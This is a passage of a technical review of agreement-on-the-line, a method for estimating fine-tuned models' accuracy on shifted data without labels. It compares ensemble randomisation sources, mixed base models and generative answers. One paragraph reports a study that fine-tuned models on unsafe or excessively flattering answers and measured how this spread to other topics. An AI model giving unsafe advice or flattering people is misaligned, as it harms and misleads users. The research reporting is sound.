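| CLIP, probe | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10C | 14.64 | 37.01 | 35.85 |
| CLIP, full | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10C | 29.37 | 69.98 | 33.57 |

Random heads gave a smaller error than reordering in all eleven rows and than subsets in ten of them. For GPT2-Medium on Reddit, the error with random heads was about a third of the error with reordering. Neither reordering nor subsets was consistently better than the other.

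The gap was even wider on OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 everyday objects in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photos). Mehra and colleagues trained CLIP probes on one style at a time and tested them on the other three, using ALine-S, which relies on the fitted line alone. With random heads, the error was between 10% and 14% for every training style. With reordering, it ranged from 21% for art to 110% for product pictures, and with subsets it was 121% for art, 78% for clip art and 93% for product pictures. An average error above 100% means that some estimates were more than double the true accuracy, because an underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100%.

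### A straight line in the wrong place

For the CLIP probes, agreement and accuracy each followed a clear line with all three kinds of ensemble, but the two lines had the same slope and intercept only with random heads. With reordering and subsetting, the agreement line was steeper and lay close to the diagonal. These models agreed with one another almost as often on damaged images as on clean ones, despite making more mistakes on the damaged ones.

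This happened even with separately drawn 10% samples, where two runs share only about a tenth of their training examples. Different data evidently didn't stop the probes from making the same mistakes. A shared starting head would explain this if part of it survives training, as derived in the previous section.

In the earlier example, a model's accuracy falls from 80% on ID data to 60% on OOD data, so the diagonal's estimate of 80% has a relative error of 33%. The errors for CLIP probes trained on reordered data or data subsets are similar, at 36% to 37%.

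The language models showed the same tilt towards the diagonal, but Mehra and colleagues note that the three sources differ less under full fine-tuning than in linear probes. They suggest that the source matters less as the base model's weights move further apart. The table only partly supports this. For OPT-125M on SNLI, reordering more than doubled the error of probes but raised that of full fine-tunes by only a third. For CLIP, it more than doubled the error under both kinds of training.

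A team without OOD labels would find this failure hard to notice. These ensembles can have a high R² for the agreement line, which is supposed to be reassuring. A line near the diagonal isn't a clear warning either, because a mild shift also produces one. On the new Wikipedia questions in SQuAD-Shifts, for example, accuracy hardly falls, so agreement shouldn't fall much either. The team can't tell from the plot alone whether the shift is mild or the models are too similar, so it has to know how the ensemble was built.

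### How firm the ranking is

For BERT, random heads barely help. Their error on Reddit is 8.62%, compared with 9.16% for reordering, and the difference on Amazon is less than two points. Mehra and colleagues report a single figure for each ensemble without a margin of error, so differences this small could be due to chance. The choice of base model can also matter more than the source of randomness. On Amazon, the error is 14.70% for BERT with random heads and 10.30% for GPT2-Medium with reordering.

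GPT2-Medium probes on SNLI are the only case in the table where subsets do best, with an error of 5.3% against 5.9% for random heads and 6.7% for reordering. This fits poorly with the explanation based on leftover starting weights, because a shared starting head should do the most damage in probes, whose features never change. It apparently did for the OPT-125M probes, where reordering gave 12.4% and random heads 5.4%. The GPT2-Medium probes may have trained long enough to lose most of their starting weights, but the study doesn't test this.

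Fully fine-tuned CLIP follows the usual ranking, but even the lowest of the three errors, 29.37%, is too large for most uses. Part of that error may be unrelated to how the ensemble was built, because the CIFAR-10C averages include every type of corruption, and for a few types agreement doesn't fit a line well even with random heads.

The comparison with subsets is also weak because the subset ensembles differ from the others in the amount of data and the learning rate, as well as in which examples each run sees. A run on a 10% sample takes a tenth as many steps per epoch, and the subset runs on language tasks used higher learning rates, presumably to compensate. For OPT-125M on SQuAD, the rate was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ with all the data, $8 \times 10^{-7}$ with half of it, $12 \times 10^{-7}$ with 30% and $40 \times 10^{-7}$ with 10%. The runs with random heads and those with reordering used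 the same amount of data and the same learning rate, so comparing them gives cleaner evidence.

To control for the amount of data, Mehra and colleagues repeated all three kinds of ensemble with training sets ranging from 10% to 100% of the data, using CLIP probes and fully fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT-125M and BERT. At each size, all the runs with random heads or reordering used the same random sample, while each subset run drew its own. They present the results as scatter plots without error figures, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap in the table, such as 6.34% against 16.21% for GPT2-Medium on Amazon, is due to the smaller training sets.

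The study also leaves unclear how light the fine-tuning on MNLI was. Its main text gives a learning rate of at most $10^{-6}$ for fully fine-tuned language models. The appendix lists rates within this limit for random heads and reordering on SQuAD ($2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4 \times 10^{-7}$), although some subset runs exceeded it. For MNLI, however, it lists $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for GPT2-Medium and $10^{-3}$ for OPT-125M, with ten times these rates for subsets. These rates are 500 to 10,000 times the stated maximum.

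The appendix labels the MNLI figures as full fine-tuning, but they may belong to linear probes, since the CLIP probes used learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$. If the label is correct, the result for fully fine-tuned OPT-125M on SNLI is weak evidence about light fine-tuning. The SQuAD results don't have this problem.

### Other settings

Random heads also made the accuracy and agreement lines match for CLIP probes on other image shifts, including satellite images from later years and re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The lines matched even when the probes were trained on only ten labelled CIFAR-10 images per class. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, as in the 2022 study.

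Mehra and colleagues then varied the learning rate and batch size of the CLIP probes. All the models fell on the same accuracy line regardless of the settings, but only the ensembles with random heads had an agreement line that matched it.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on SQuAD with three methods that train only a small number of weights, and tested the models on Reddit. The methods were LoRA; IA3, which learns factors that scale the signals inside a frozen model; and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, the constants added within the layers. With random heads, the agreement lines for all three methods lined up with the one for full fine-tuning. Reordering the data and training on subsets again did not produce a match. A team that can't run several full fine-tunes could therefore use one of these methods, although this test covers only one base model and one shift.

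The CLIP results also weaken the earlier finding that agreement-on-the-line occurs only in neural networks. Baek and colleagues did not find it in linear classifiers trained directly on image pixels, but linear probes, which are also linear classifiers, show it on CLIP's features when they are randomly initialised. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, have since proved the phenomenon for randomly initialised linear classifiers in a simplified setting.

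### Long training makes the source less important

Networks trained from scratch don't depend on random heads in this way. Mehra and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, with a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, and tested it on images with artificial snow. The agreement line matched the accuracy line whether the runs differed in their starting weights, data order or training subset.

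*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found something similar in language models trained from scratch, each with 300 million parameters and 200 million training tokens (word pieces). Some models differed only in their starting weights, others only in data order, and others in both. The study combined the models' predictions, which works better when the models make different mistakes. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit, and data order helped slightly more than starting weights. The study didn't measure agreement on shifted data, but its result fits the idea that long training turns any small difference between runs into a large one.

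Ordinary fine-tuning lies between these cases. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT for three epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Mehra and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD for up to 20 epochs at one hundredth of that rate. Reordering might work better at more typical rates than it did in their experiments, but they tested different learning rates only on CLIP probes, so this remains open for fully fine-tuned language models.

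### Earlier work on fine-tuning seeds

To separate the effect of the head from that of data order, Dodge and colleagues combined each of 25 random heads with each of 25 data orders on three small tasks. They did the same with 15 heads and 15 orders on a larger task, for a total of 2,100 runs. The head had only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. The table shows the standard deviation of the validation scores, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

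| Task | Training examples | Only order varies | Only head varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| RTE (entailment) | 2,500 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,600 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| SST (sentiment of film reviews) | 67,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 |

Either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together. On the three small tasks, part of the variation came from failed runs that did little better than always giving the most common label.

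When Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seeds, the head mattered more than the data order on the small tasks but less on SST. They suggest this may be because SST has more data to reorder and gives the model more updates in which to move away from its starting weights. This fits the ResNet18 results, where long training made the starting weights matter less.

These results need not conflict with the advantage of random heads, because Dodge and colleagues measured how much ID scores vary, while the estimation method depends on how far agreement falls on OOD data. Data order could affect ID scores as much as the head does and still leave the models making the same mistakes on OOD text.

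Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured agreement under the name "consistency". They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the models averaged 85.1% accuracy, but two models gave the same answer 94.8% of the time. Both were right on 82.4% of the questions and both were wrong on 12.3%. Since each model was wrong on about 15% of the questions, it shared more than four fifths of its errors with the other model. If the errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on only about 2% of the questions.

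On COPA, a task about causes and effects, agreement (67.6%) was lower than average accuracy (73.2%), but accuracy varied widely between seeds. The BoolQ figures are a clear sign that fine-tunes of one base model can share most of their errors even on ID data. These figures don't show whether agreement-on-the-line would fail under a distribution shift, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test one. Nor did they vary the head and the data order separately.

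Seeds can also make models differ too much on new data. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models on MNLI, varying only the random initialization of the head and the order of the data. The models' ID accuracies were within 1.2 points of one another. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on one part of HANS, a test set that exposes models that rely on shared words instead of grammar. The sentence pairs in this part swap subject and object, so the first sentence ("the doctor visited the lawyer") doesn't imply the second ("the lawyer visited the doctor").

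*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues of the same 100 models. On the larger group of HANS pairs that includes these swaps, some models used grammar and did fairly well, while others treated the sentences much like unordered collections of words and failed. The two groups sat in separate basins of the loss surface (regions of good solutions with worse ones between them), so light fine-tuning of one base model can lead to very different solutions. This doesn't help with estimating accuracy, because a line based on ID accuracy would give nearly the same estimate for a model that scores 0% and one that scores 66%.

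Evidence of this kind is scarcer for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare large models across several fine-tuning seeds because each run is expensive. That study used three seeds per model, but it examined cognitive biases, not accuracy on shifted data.

### What to randomise in practice

On this evidence, a team should draw a new random head for every run and train each run on the full training set. Also shuffling the data differently for each run is probably harmless, although Mehra and colleagues changed only one source of variation at a time. The runs should stop at different points so that their ID accuracies vary. ALine-D needs at least three models, and using more is safer.

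Changing the seed doesn't guarantee that the intended part of training changes. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that its seed controlled the starting weights and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) but, by mistake, not the data shuffling. All three runs for each setting therefore saw the examples in the same order.

That mistake would do little harm to agreement-on-the-line, because the starting weights still differed. The opposite mistake, reshuffling the data but keeping the same initial head weights, would produce the kind of ensemble that worked badly in 2024. A team can rule it out by comparing the head weights of two runs before the first training step.

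Baek and colleagues showed that, for networks trained from scratch, checkpoints from a single training run can be enough. On CIFAR-10.1, ALine-D's estimates were off by 2.19 points for checkpoints of one ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.11 points for a collection of independently trained models. On ImageNetV2, they were off by 3.61 points for checkpoints of one ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 2.06 points for a collection of independently trained models.

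This result may not carry over to light fine-tuning. All checkpoints of one run share the same starting head, data and data order, so they lack the variation in starting heads that was the only reliable source of differences. They would also share any errors caused by leftover starting weights, which would make the accuracy estimate too high. The 2024 experiments don't test ensembles made only of checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run.

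The better option is to train at least two more models with new heads. For linear probes this takes very little compute, because the base model is frozen and processes the training data only once for all the heads. For larger fine-tunes, LoRA or BitFit reduces the resources needed. The team can still use checkpoints to get a wider range of ID accuracies, but it should mainly compare checkpoints from different runs.

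If further training is impossible, labelling a small OOD sample may be more useful than estimating accuracy from checkpoints. With 200 randomly chosen examples, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

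## Building the ensemble from several pretrained models

Some teams already have fine-tunes of several base models, because they are comparing the bases or can download fine-tunes from a site such as Hugging Face. Fine-tunes of different bases are less likely to make identical mistakes, but they may differ too much for the estimate, which relies on one accuracy line for the whole ensemble. Models with different pretraining may lie on different lines. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Mehra and colleagues also point out that fine-tunes of different bases might agree too rarely, or that their agreement might depend on how similar their pretraining data are. The agreement points would then scatter instead of forming a line.

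### Effective robustness

A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy predicts. The measure comes from research on image classifiers, and Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, apply it to F1 scores. If the baseline models follow a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ on the probit scale, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

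$$\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\left(a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b\right).$$

If baseline models with 80% ID accuracy get 60% on OOD data, a model with the same ID accuracy that gets 65% on OOD data has an effective robustness of 5 points. Accuracy-on-the-line holds when every model's effective robustness is close to zero.

The model families in a mixed ensemble can lie on different lines even when a single line fits all the models well. For example, suppose two families of equal size lie on parallel lines with a slope of 0.94 on the probit scale, and at 80% ID accuracy one has 60% OOD accuracy and the other 65%. A single line fitted to all the models runs halfway between the two, so at 80% ID accuracy it is about 2.5 points too high for one family and too low for the other. If the ID accuracies in both families are spread evenly on the probit scale between 50% and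 90%, this line still has an R² of about 0.97. If the families differ by ten points instead of five, the errors double and R² falls to 0.87.

Low agreement between models from different bases isn't a problem in itself, as long as it falls by the right amount on OOD data. Uneven agreement is more of a problem, because if fine-tunes of the same base share their OOD errors but fine-tunes of different bases don't, same-base and different-base pairs will follow different lines.

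In vision, pretraining changes effective robustness. Mehra and colleagues cite earlier findings that linear probes on CLIP and on three other image models (EfficientNet, ViT and BYOL) follow different accuracy trends, and that CLIP-style models pretrained on different image collections can differ in OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. Baek and colleagues note that on some shifts, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained from scratch. They also excluded pretrained networks from two tests whose OOD images came from ImageNet, because those networks had already trained on ImageNet.

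Models with different pretraining don't always fall on different lines. Baek and colleagues found the same trend on the eight shifts in their main comparison, whether models started from pretrained or untrained weights. The satellite-image collection, for example, contained 161 models, of which 37 started from ImageNet weights and two from CLIP.

### Eleven language models on one line

Mehra and colleagues tested mixed ensembles of language models with eleven bases:

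| Family | Base models | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M, 350M, 1.3B | full |
| GPT-2 | Small, Medium, Large, XL | full |
| GPT-Neo | 135M | full |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 7B | LoRA |

They fine-tuned these models on SQuAD and tested them on the four SQuAD-Shifts sets. For text classification, they used MNLI as ID data and MNLI-Mismatched and SNLI as OOD data. On each shift, the ID and OOD accuracies of all the models fell on one line. The agreement of model pairs, including pairs with different base models, fell on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

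Three of the six shifts are weak tests of mixing base models. Scores hardly fall on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles or MNLI-Mismatched, so models of any origin will lie near the diagonal. Reddit, Amazon and SNLI are stronger tests. For these, Mehra and colleagues show the match between families in scatter plots but give no slope or R² for each base model, so the plots could hide small differences. Large differences are unlikely, because ALine-D's average error for mixed ensembles with random heads was below 4% of the true score on all three.

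Their result for text contrasts with the evidence from vision, and they suspect this is because the language models' pretraining data were more alike than the image models'. They didn't test this, for example by comparing models pretrained on deliberately different corpora. They also didn't build mixed ensembles for images, where they used only CLIP.

The eleven bases also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. They belong to four families, and the different sizes within a family had much the same pretraining. Mehra and colleagues describe Alpaca and Vicuna as versions of Llama 2 with further training to follow instructions, so they share its pretraining too. In the experiment, four families from 2019 to 2023 shared a line on these shifts, but another family might not fall on it.

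### Other evidence from question answering

The leaderboard systems that Miller and colleagues tested in 2020 cover a wider range of models, including both pretrained models and older designs without a pretrained transformer. On each SQuAD-Shifts set, their scores nevertheless followed a common line when plotted against their scores on Wikipedia. On the ordinary F1 scale, the slope was 1.02 for the New York Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon, so a model that scored one point higher on Wikipedia typically scored 1.36 points higher on Amazon reviews.

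The 99 models in Baek and colleagues' early language test came from this collection. ALine-D's average error on that test was small, at 2.8 F1 points, so the result supports mixing very different models, though only for the Amazon shift.

An average error can hide individual failures. XLNet, the best system on Wikipedia, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times, compared with about 2 for BERT. Its exact-match score fell by 40 points, which suggests that many of its answers overlapped the correct span without matching it. XLNet-123, fine-tuned from the same base model, had no such drop, so differences in pretraining can't explain the failure. The cause must be in one team's fine-tuning or text processing, and Miller and colleagues ruled out only the most obvious explanation, unusual punctuation characters.

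Awadalla and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. The set included BERT and related models, T5 and BART, and models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2 and OPT. When they fine-tuned these models with a new span head, all three kinds of architecture followed the same trend. Among the BERT and GPT-2 models, effective robustness also varied little with size.

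The way they adapted a model to the task mattered more:

| Adaptation to SQuAD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|
| New span head, all weights trained | about zero (the baseline) |
| New span head, few training examples | about zero |
| Adapters, prefix tuning or LoRA | no noticeable difference from training all weights |
| RXF or FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness | about zero |
| No new head, model trained to write the answer | above zero, especially with few training examples |
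| No training, with or without examples in the prompt | above zero |

Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, and prefix tuning trains extra vectors that the model reads before the input.

These results fit well with the single line found in the 2024 experiment. All the models in that experiment had a task head, and it combined full fine-tuning with LoRA, which doesn't move a model off the trend, according to Awadalla and colleagues. The models that left the trend had either no new head or no task training. On this evidence, a team can mix architectures, sizes and numbers of trainable weights in an ensemble, but it shouldn't combine models that have a span head with models that write their answers.

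Awadalla and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their study can't show whether agreement would have followed the same trend. Their main comparison averages over all 15 OOD datasets, which can hide nonlinear trends on individual datasets. Most individual datasets resembled the average, but three did not. On the new Wikipedia questions from SQuAD-Shifts, all models lay very close to the diagonal, which is still a linear trend and so doesn't harm the estimate.

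SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with text from Google searches, is more of a problem. Some models without a new head lay above the fine-tuned ones and others below, so one line couldn't describe them all. The trends were also flatter, so large gains on SQuAD brought only small gains on SearchQA. That alone wouldn't prevent an estimate, because the method fits the slope. Mehra and colleagues cite SearchQA as a dataset where accuracy-on-the-line fails.

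On DROP, whose questions require steps such as counting or arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD, and quickly after that. A line fitted mostly to weak models would therefore underestimate the performance of strong ones. An ensemble that combines small and large base models is particularly at risk because it is likely to have models on both sides of such a threshold.

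### Newer base models

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no test of agreement-on-the-line on base models released in 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared line in behaviour instead of accuracy. They fine-tuned five models (Llama 3, Falcon Mamba, the 2025 model OLMo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on either unsafe or excessively flattering answers. For example, they trained a model on unsafe medical advice and then measured how often it gave unsafe advice on medicine and on home repairs.

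On the probit scale, the rate on one topic was close to a linear function of the rate on the other. In the main comparison, a single line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of topics.

The researchers then fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, which is closer to what a team does when it adds a new base model to an ensemble. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 contributed to the prediction error. When the training topic was extreme sports and the new topic was medicine, its line had a slope of 0.16, while the slopes of the other four models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A good fit to the pooled models therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a new model.

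Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the line depended on which layers they trained. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a flatter line than training only the first three in all ten pairs of topics. By contrast, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA changed the slope for the larger Qwen model by at most 0.13. They didn't measure accuracy or agreement, so these results are only indirect evidence about mixed ensembles.

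The evidence against mixing linear probes with full fine-tunes is more direct. On average across the ten image shifts described in the background section, full fine-tuning gave higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy than linear probing. Two groups of models that differ this way can't lie on the same rising line.

Results on natural language inference give another reason for caution. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on 128 examples from SNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50%. SciTail contains sentence pairs based on science questions, and PAWS contains pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

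| Base model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 50.6 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 64.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

The four models could plausibly share a line on MNLI, but not on SciTail or PAWS. The larger OLMo 2 model was two points better than the larger OPT model on SNLI, but 16 points worse on SciTail and 20 points better on PAWS. Relative to OLMo 2, OPT therefore has positive effective robustness on SciTail and negative effective robustness on PAWS, so neither family is more robust on both.

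Boglioni and colleagues didn't fit lines across the two families, and their models differ in important ways from those of the 2024 experiment. They used the base model's own output layer instead of a new head, and they trained on very few examples. In question answering, the models that deviated from the common trend were ones without a new head. They also couldn't rule out that some of the test sets were in the pretraining data, which would raise a model's score on those sets alone. Their results don't refute the single line for fine-tuned models with a task head, but they show that models sharing a line on SNLI and MNLI don't necessarily share one on other datasets for the same task.

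### When to mix base models

If a team can train its own models, it is safer to fine-tune a single base model with different randomly initialized heads. All the models then share the same pretraining, so differences between bases can't put them on different lines relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy.

Mixing base models makes sense when the team wants to compare several of them anyway, or when one is too expensive to fine-tune repeatedly. In the second case, several small models can supply most of the pairs, and the large model needs only one fine-tuning run. Models of different sizes also tend to differ in ID accuracy, which helps in fitting a line. However, the estimate for the large model depends on the assumption that it falls on the same line as the small models.

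More variety in the ensemble doesn't always improve the estimate. Baek and colleagues compared single-architecture and mixed-architecture ensembles of image networks. The mixed ensembles gave smaller errors on CIFAR-10.1 and on images with artificial fog, but the single-architecture ones did better on satellite images.

The team can combine the two approaches by training several random heads on each base. Three bases with four heads each give 66 pairs, 18 of which share a base. The team can then fit an agreement line to each base separately before pooling the bases. If the lines clearly differ, it should estimate each base's accuracy from that base's own runs.

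Using off-the-shelf fine-tuned models saves the team from training its own, but the team has to find out how the publishers trained them, because extra training data can move a model off the line. In the 2020 study, Delphi, a system trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets, scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, so an estimate based on the common line would have been too low. Many other systems with extra data stayed near the line.

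The ID score can be wrong too. Miller and colleagues found that the makers of three leaderboard systems had trained them on SQuAD's public development set, which others use for validation. A team that validated these systems on the same questions would get inflated ID scores, so its OOD estimates would be too high. Measuring ID accuracy on newly labelled examples from the original source is safer.

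Downloaded models that were fine-tuned from the same base may also have started with the same head, because training scripts often have a fixed default seed. If the publishers don't report their seeds, the team should use at most one of these models per base, or train new heads itself.

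## Models that write their answers or are prompted without fine-tuning

Most language models in use today have no task head, unlike nearly all the models discussed so far. They write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time through a pretrained output layer, and people often prompt them without fine-tuning. To use agreement-on-the-line with such models, a team has to decide when two written answers count as the same and find another source of differences between the models, because there is no head to randomise.

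### When two written answers agree

For short answers, the F1 overlap between two models' answers measures agreement in written text just as it does for spans.

If a task has a single final result, a script can extract that result and ignore the rest of the answer. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) had small models write out solutions to arithmetic problems, then used a script to extract and round the final number from each. Two models counted as agreeing if their rounded numbers matched, even if their reasoning differed.

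Wording is a bigger problem for written answers than for spans. Suppose the reference answer is "1941" and a model writes "The US entered the war in 1941". Without the articles, the sentence has five words, and one of them is in the reference, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 1/3. If a second model writes the same sentence, the two agree perfectly although each scores only 1/3. Shared phrasing therefore has the same effect as a shared mistake. Fine-tuning on short answers should remove most of this effect, because the models learn the format. With untuned models, a team can extract the short answer before comparing. It should also use the same matching rule for accuracy and agreement. If a lenient grader decides what is correct but only identical strings count as agreement, there is no reason to expect the accuracy and agreement lines to match.

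There is no settled measure of agreement for long answers, and Mehra and colleagues leave long-form text to future work. One option is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close the embeddings are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did this for 100 open-ended requests and found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that such a figure means little without a good baseline. The earlier study compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which are bound to be less alike. A fairer baseline would be answers to the same request that express different ideas. Using embeddings to estimate accuracy poses a further problem, because "in 1941" and "in 1942" are close in meaning but only one of them is right.

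Another option is to measure how surprising one model finds the other's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed a question and the first model's answer to a second model, which assigns a probability to each token. Their score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the second model's probability for the $t$-th of $T$ answer tokens. A high score suggests an error. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one in 73% of comparisons on average, against 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. This helps a team find individual wrong answers. But the score runs from 1 to infinity and has no counterpart on the accuracy scale, so it can't replace agreement in the line.

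### GPT-2 trained to write SQuAD answers

To test agreement-on-the-line on generated answers, Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA on SQuAD for at most four epochs. They joined each passage, question and answer into one text and trained the model to predict only the answer tokens and a line break marking the end. They then computed the F1 score of the text the model generated before the line break.

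In place of random heads, they gave each run different random LoRA weights. Because LoRA's correction $BA$ starts at zero, all runs begin as exactly the same model, whereas runs with random heads give different answers from the beginning. The random $A$ matters once training starts. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

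$$-\eta\, G A^\top A$$

instead of $-\eta\, G$. $A$ thus determines which parts of the gradient get through, and runs with different $A$ learn in different directions. (The experiment used AdamW, which rescales the steps, but they still depend on $A$.)

The other two ensembles varied the data order or gave each run its own random half of the data. The table shows the error of ALine-S as a share of the true score and, in brackets, in F1 points.

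| Test set | Random LoRA weights | Data ordering | Data subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13.93% (3.54) | 12.05% (2.96) | 16.43% (3.12) |
| Reddit | 6.60% (1.70) | 6.57% (1.77) | 10.08% (2.05) |
| New Wikipedia | 4.88% (1.29) | 5.91% (1.65) | 7.47% (1.78) |
| New York Times | 5.06% (1.48) | 5.41% (1.52) | 8.32% (1.66) |

Agreement-on-the-line appeared with all three sources of randomness. Reordering did slightly better than random weights on Amazon and about equally well on Reddit, whereas with span heads it had nearly tripled GPT2-Medium's error on Reddit. Subsetting had the largest relative errors here, partly because its models were weaker. On Amazon, its error in F1 points was smaller than that of random weights.

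All these models were weak. Dividing the error in points by the relative error gives a typical score on Amazon of about 25 for the runs with random weights and 19 for the subset runs, while the large BERT model in the background section scored 80.8 on the same questions. The experiment is therefore evidence about models that write poor answers, and an error of three points is large for a model that scores 25.

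Mehra and colleagues attribute the result to the large search space of a model that can write any token, which they say makes the runs differ enough whatever the source of randomness. They didn't test this explanation, and it may not be sufficient, because a span head also has many possible outputs (11,325 spans in a passage of 150 tokens). One could test it by restricting the writing model to text that occurs in the passage. If the explanation is right, reordering should then work worse.

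At least two other differences could explain the result. The learning rate was $10^{-4}$, 500 times the rate for GPT2-Medium with span heads. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, but these runs may still have moved further apart. The second difference is that a model that writes its answers has no untrained head. If reordering fails with span heads because all runs keep traces of the same random head, as suggested earlier, that problem can't arise here. LoRA alone is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-2 with LoRA and a span head still needed random heads.

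The researchers also fine-tuned several GPT and OPT models to write answers, using the same settings. Agreement-on-the-line held across these base models on all four SQuAD-Shifts sets and on a test set from MLQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset, where they used the English side of questions translated between English and Spanish. They present these results as scatter plots without error figures. Since every model in this ensemble writes its answers, the result doesn't conflict with the earlier advice against mixing such models with models that have a span head.

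### Prompting without fine-tuning

A prompted model has no fine-tuning data, so "in-distribution" loses its usual meaning and refers only to the dataset for which the team has labels. There is also less reason to expect a line, because runs of one fine-tuning recipe learn the same task from the same examples, while models without fine-tuning differ in what they learned during pretraining.

Mehra and colleagues ran only one test of this kind, and the result was negative. They evaluated checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, from different stages of pretraining. The evaluation was zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt. F1 on the OOD data was only weakly related to F1 on the ID data, and the linear relationship between ID and OOD agreement was also weak. They conclude that effective robustness varies widely during pretraining. A team without OOD labels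 could at least have seen from the scattered agreement that it couldn't rely on an estimate of OOD performance.

By contrast, the accuracy and agreement lines matched for the few-shot CLIP probes mentioned earlier, which had random heads and only ten labelled images per class. "Few-shot" here means training on a few examples, whereas for language models it often means putting a few examples in the prompt. A little training with a new head may be enough to make the lines match, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two experiments also differ in model, task and type of data.

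Results from one pretraining run can't show whether agreement-on-the-line holds for prompted models in general. The study didn't test ensembles of finished models from different developers, or one model with different prompts. In other work, *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023) used disagreement to estimate the error of language models that extract key phrases from text, in zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned settings. It reports an average error as low as 0.4% for these estimates, and an average improvement of 13.8% over using another language model's answers as labels. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 12 label-free methods on ten datasets and got the lowest errors with their own methods, which use the model's uncertainty.

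### Shared mistakes in recent models

A team that prompts several existing models depends on their development having made them different. Recent studies suggest that they share many mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

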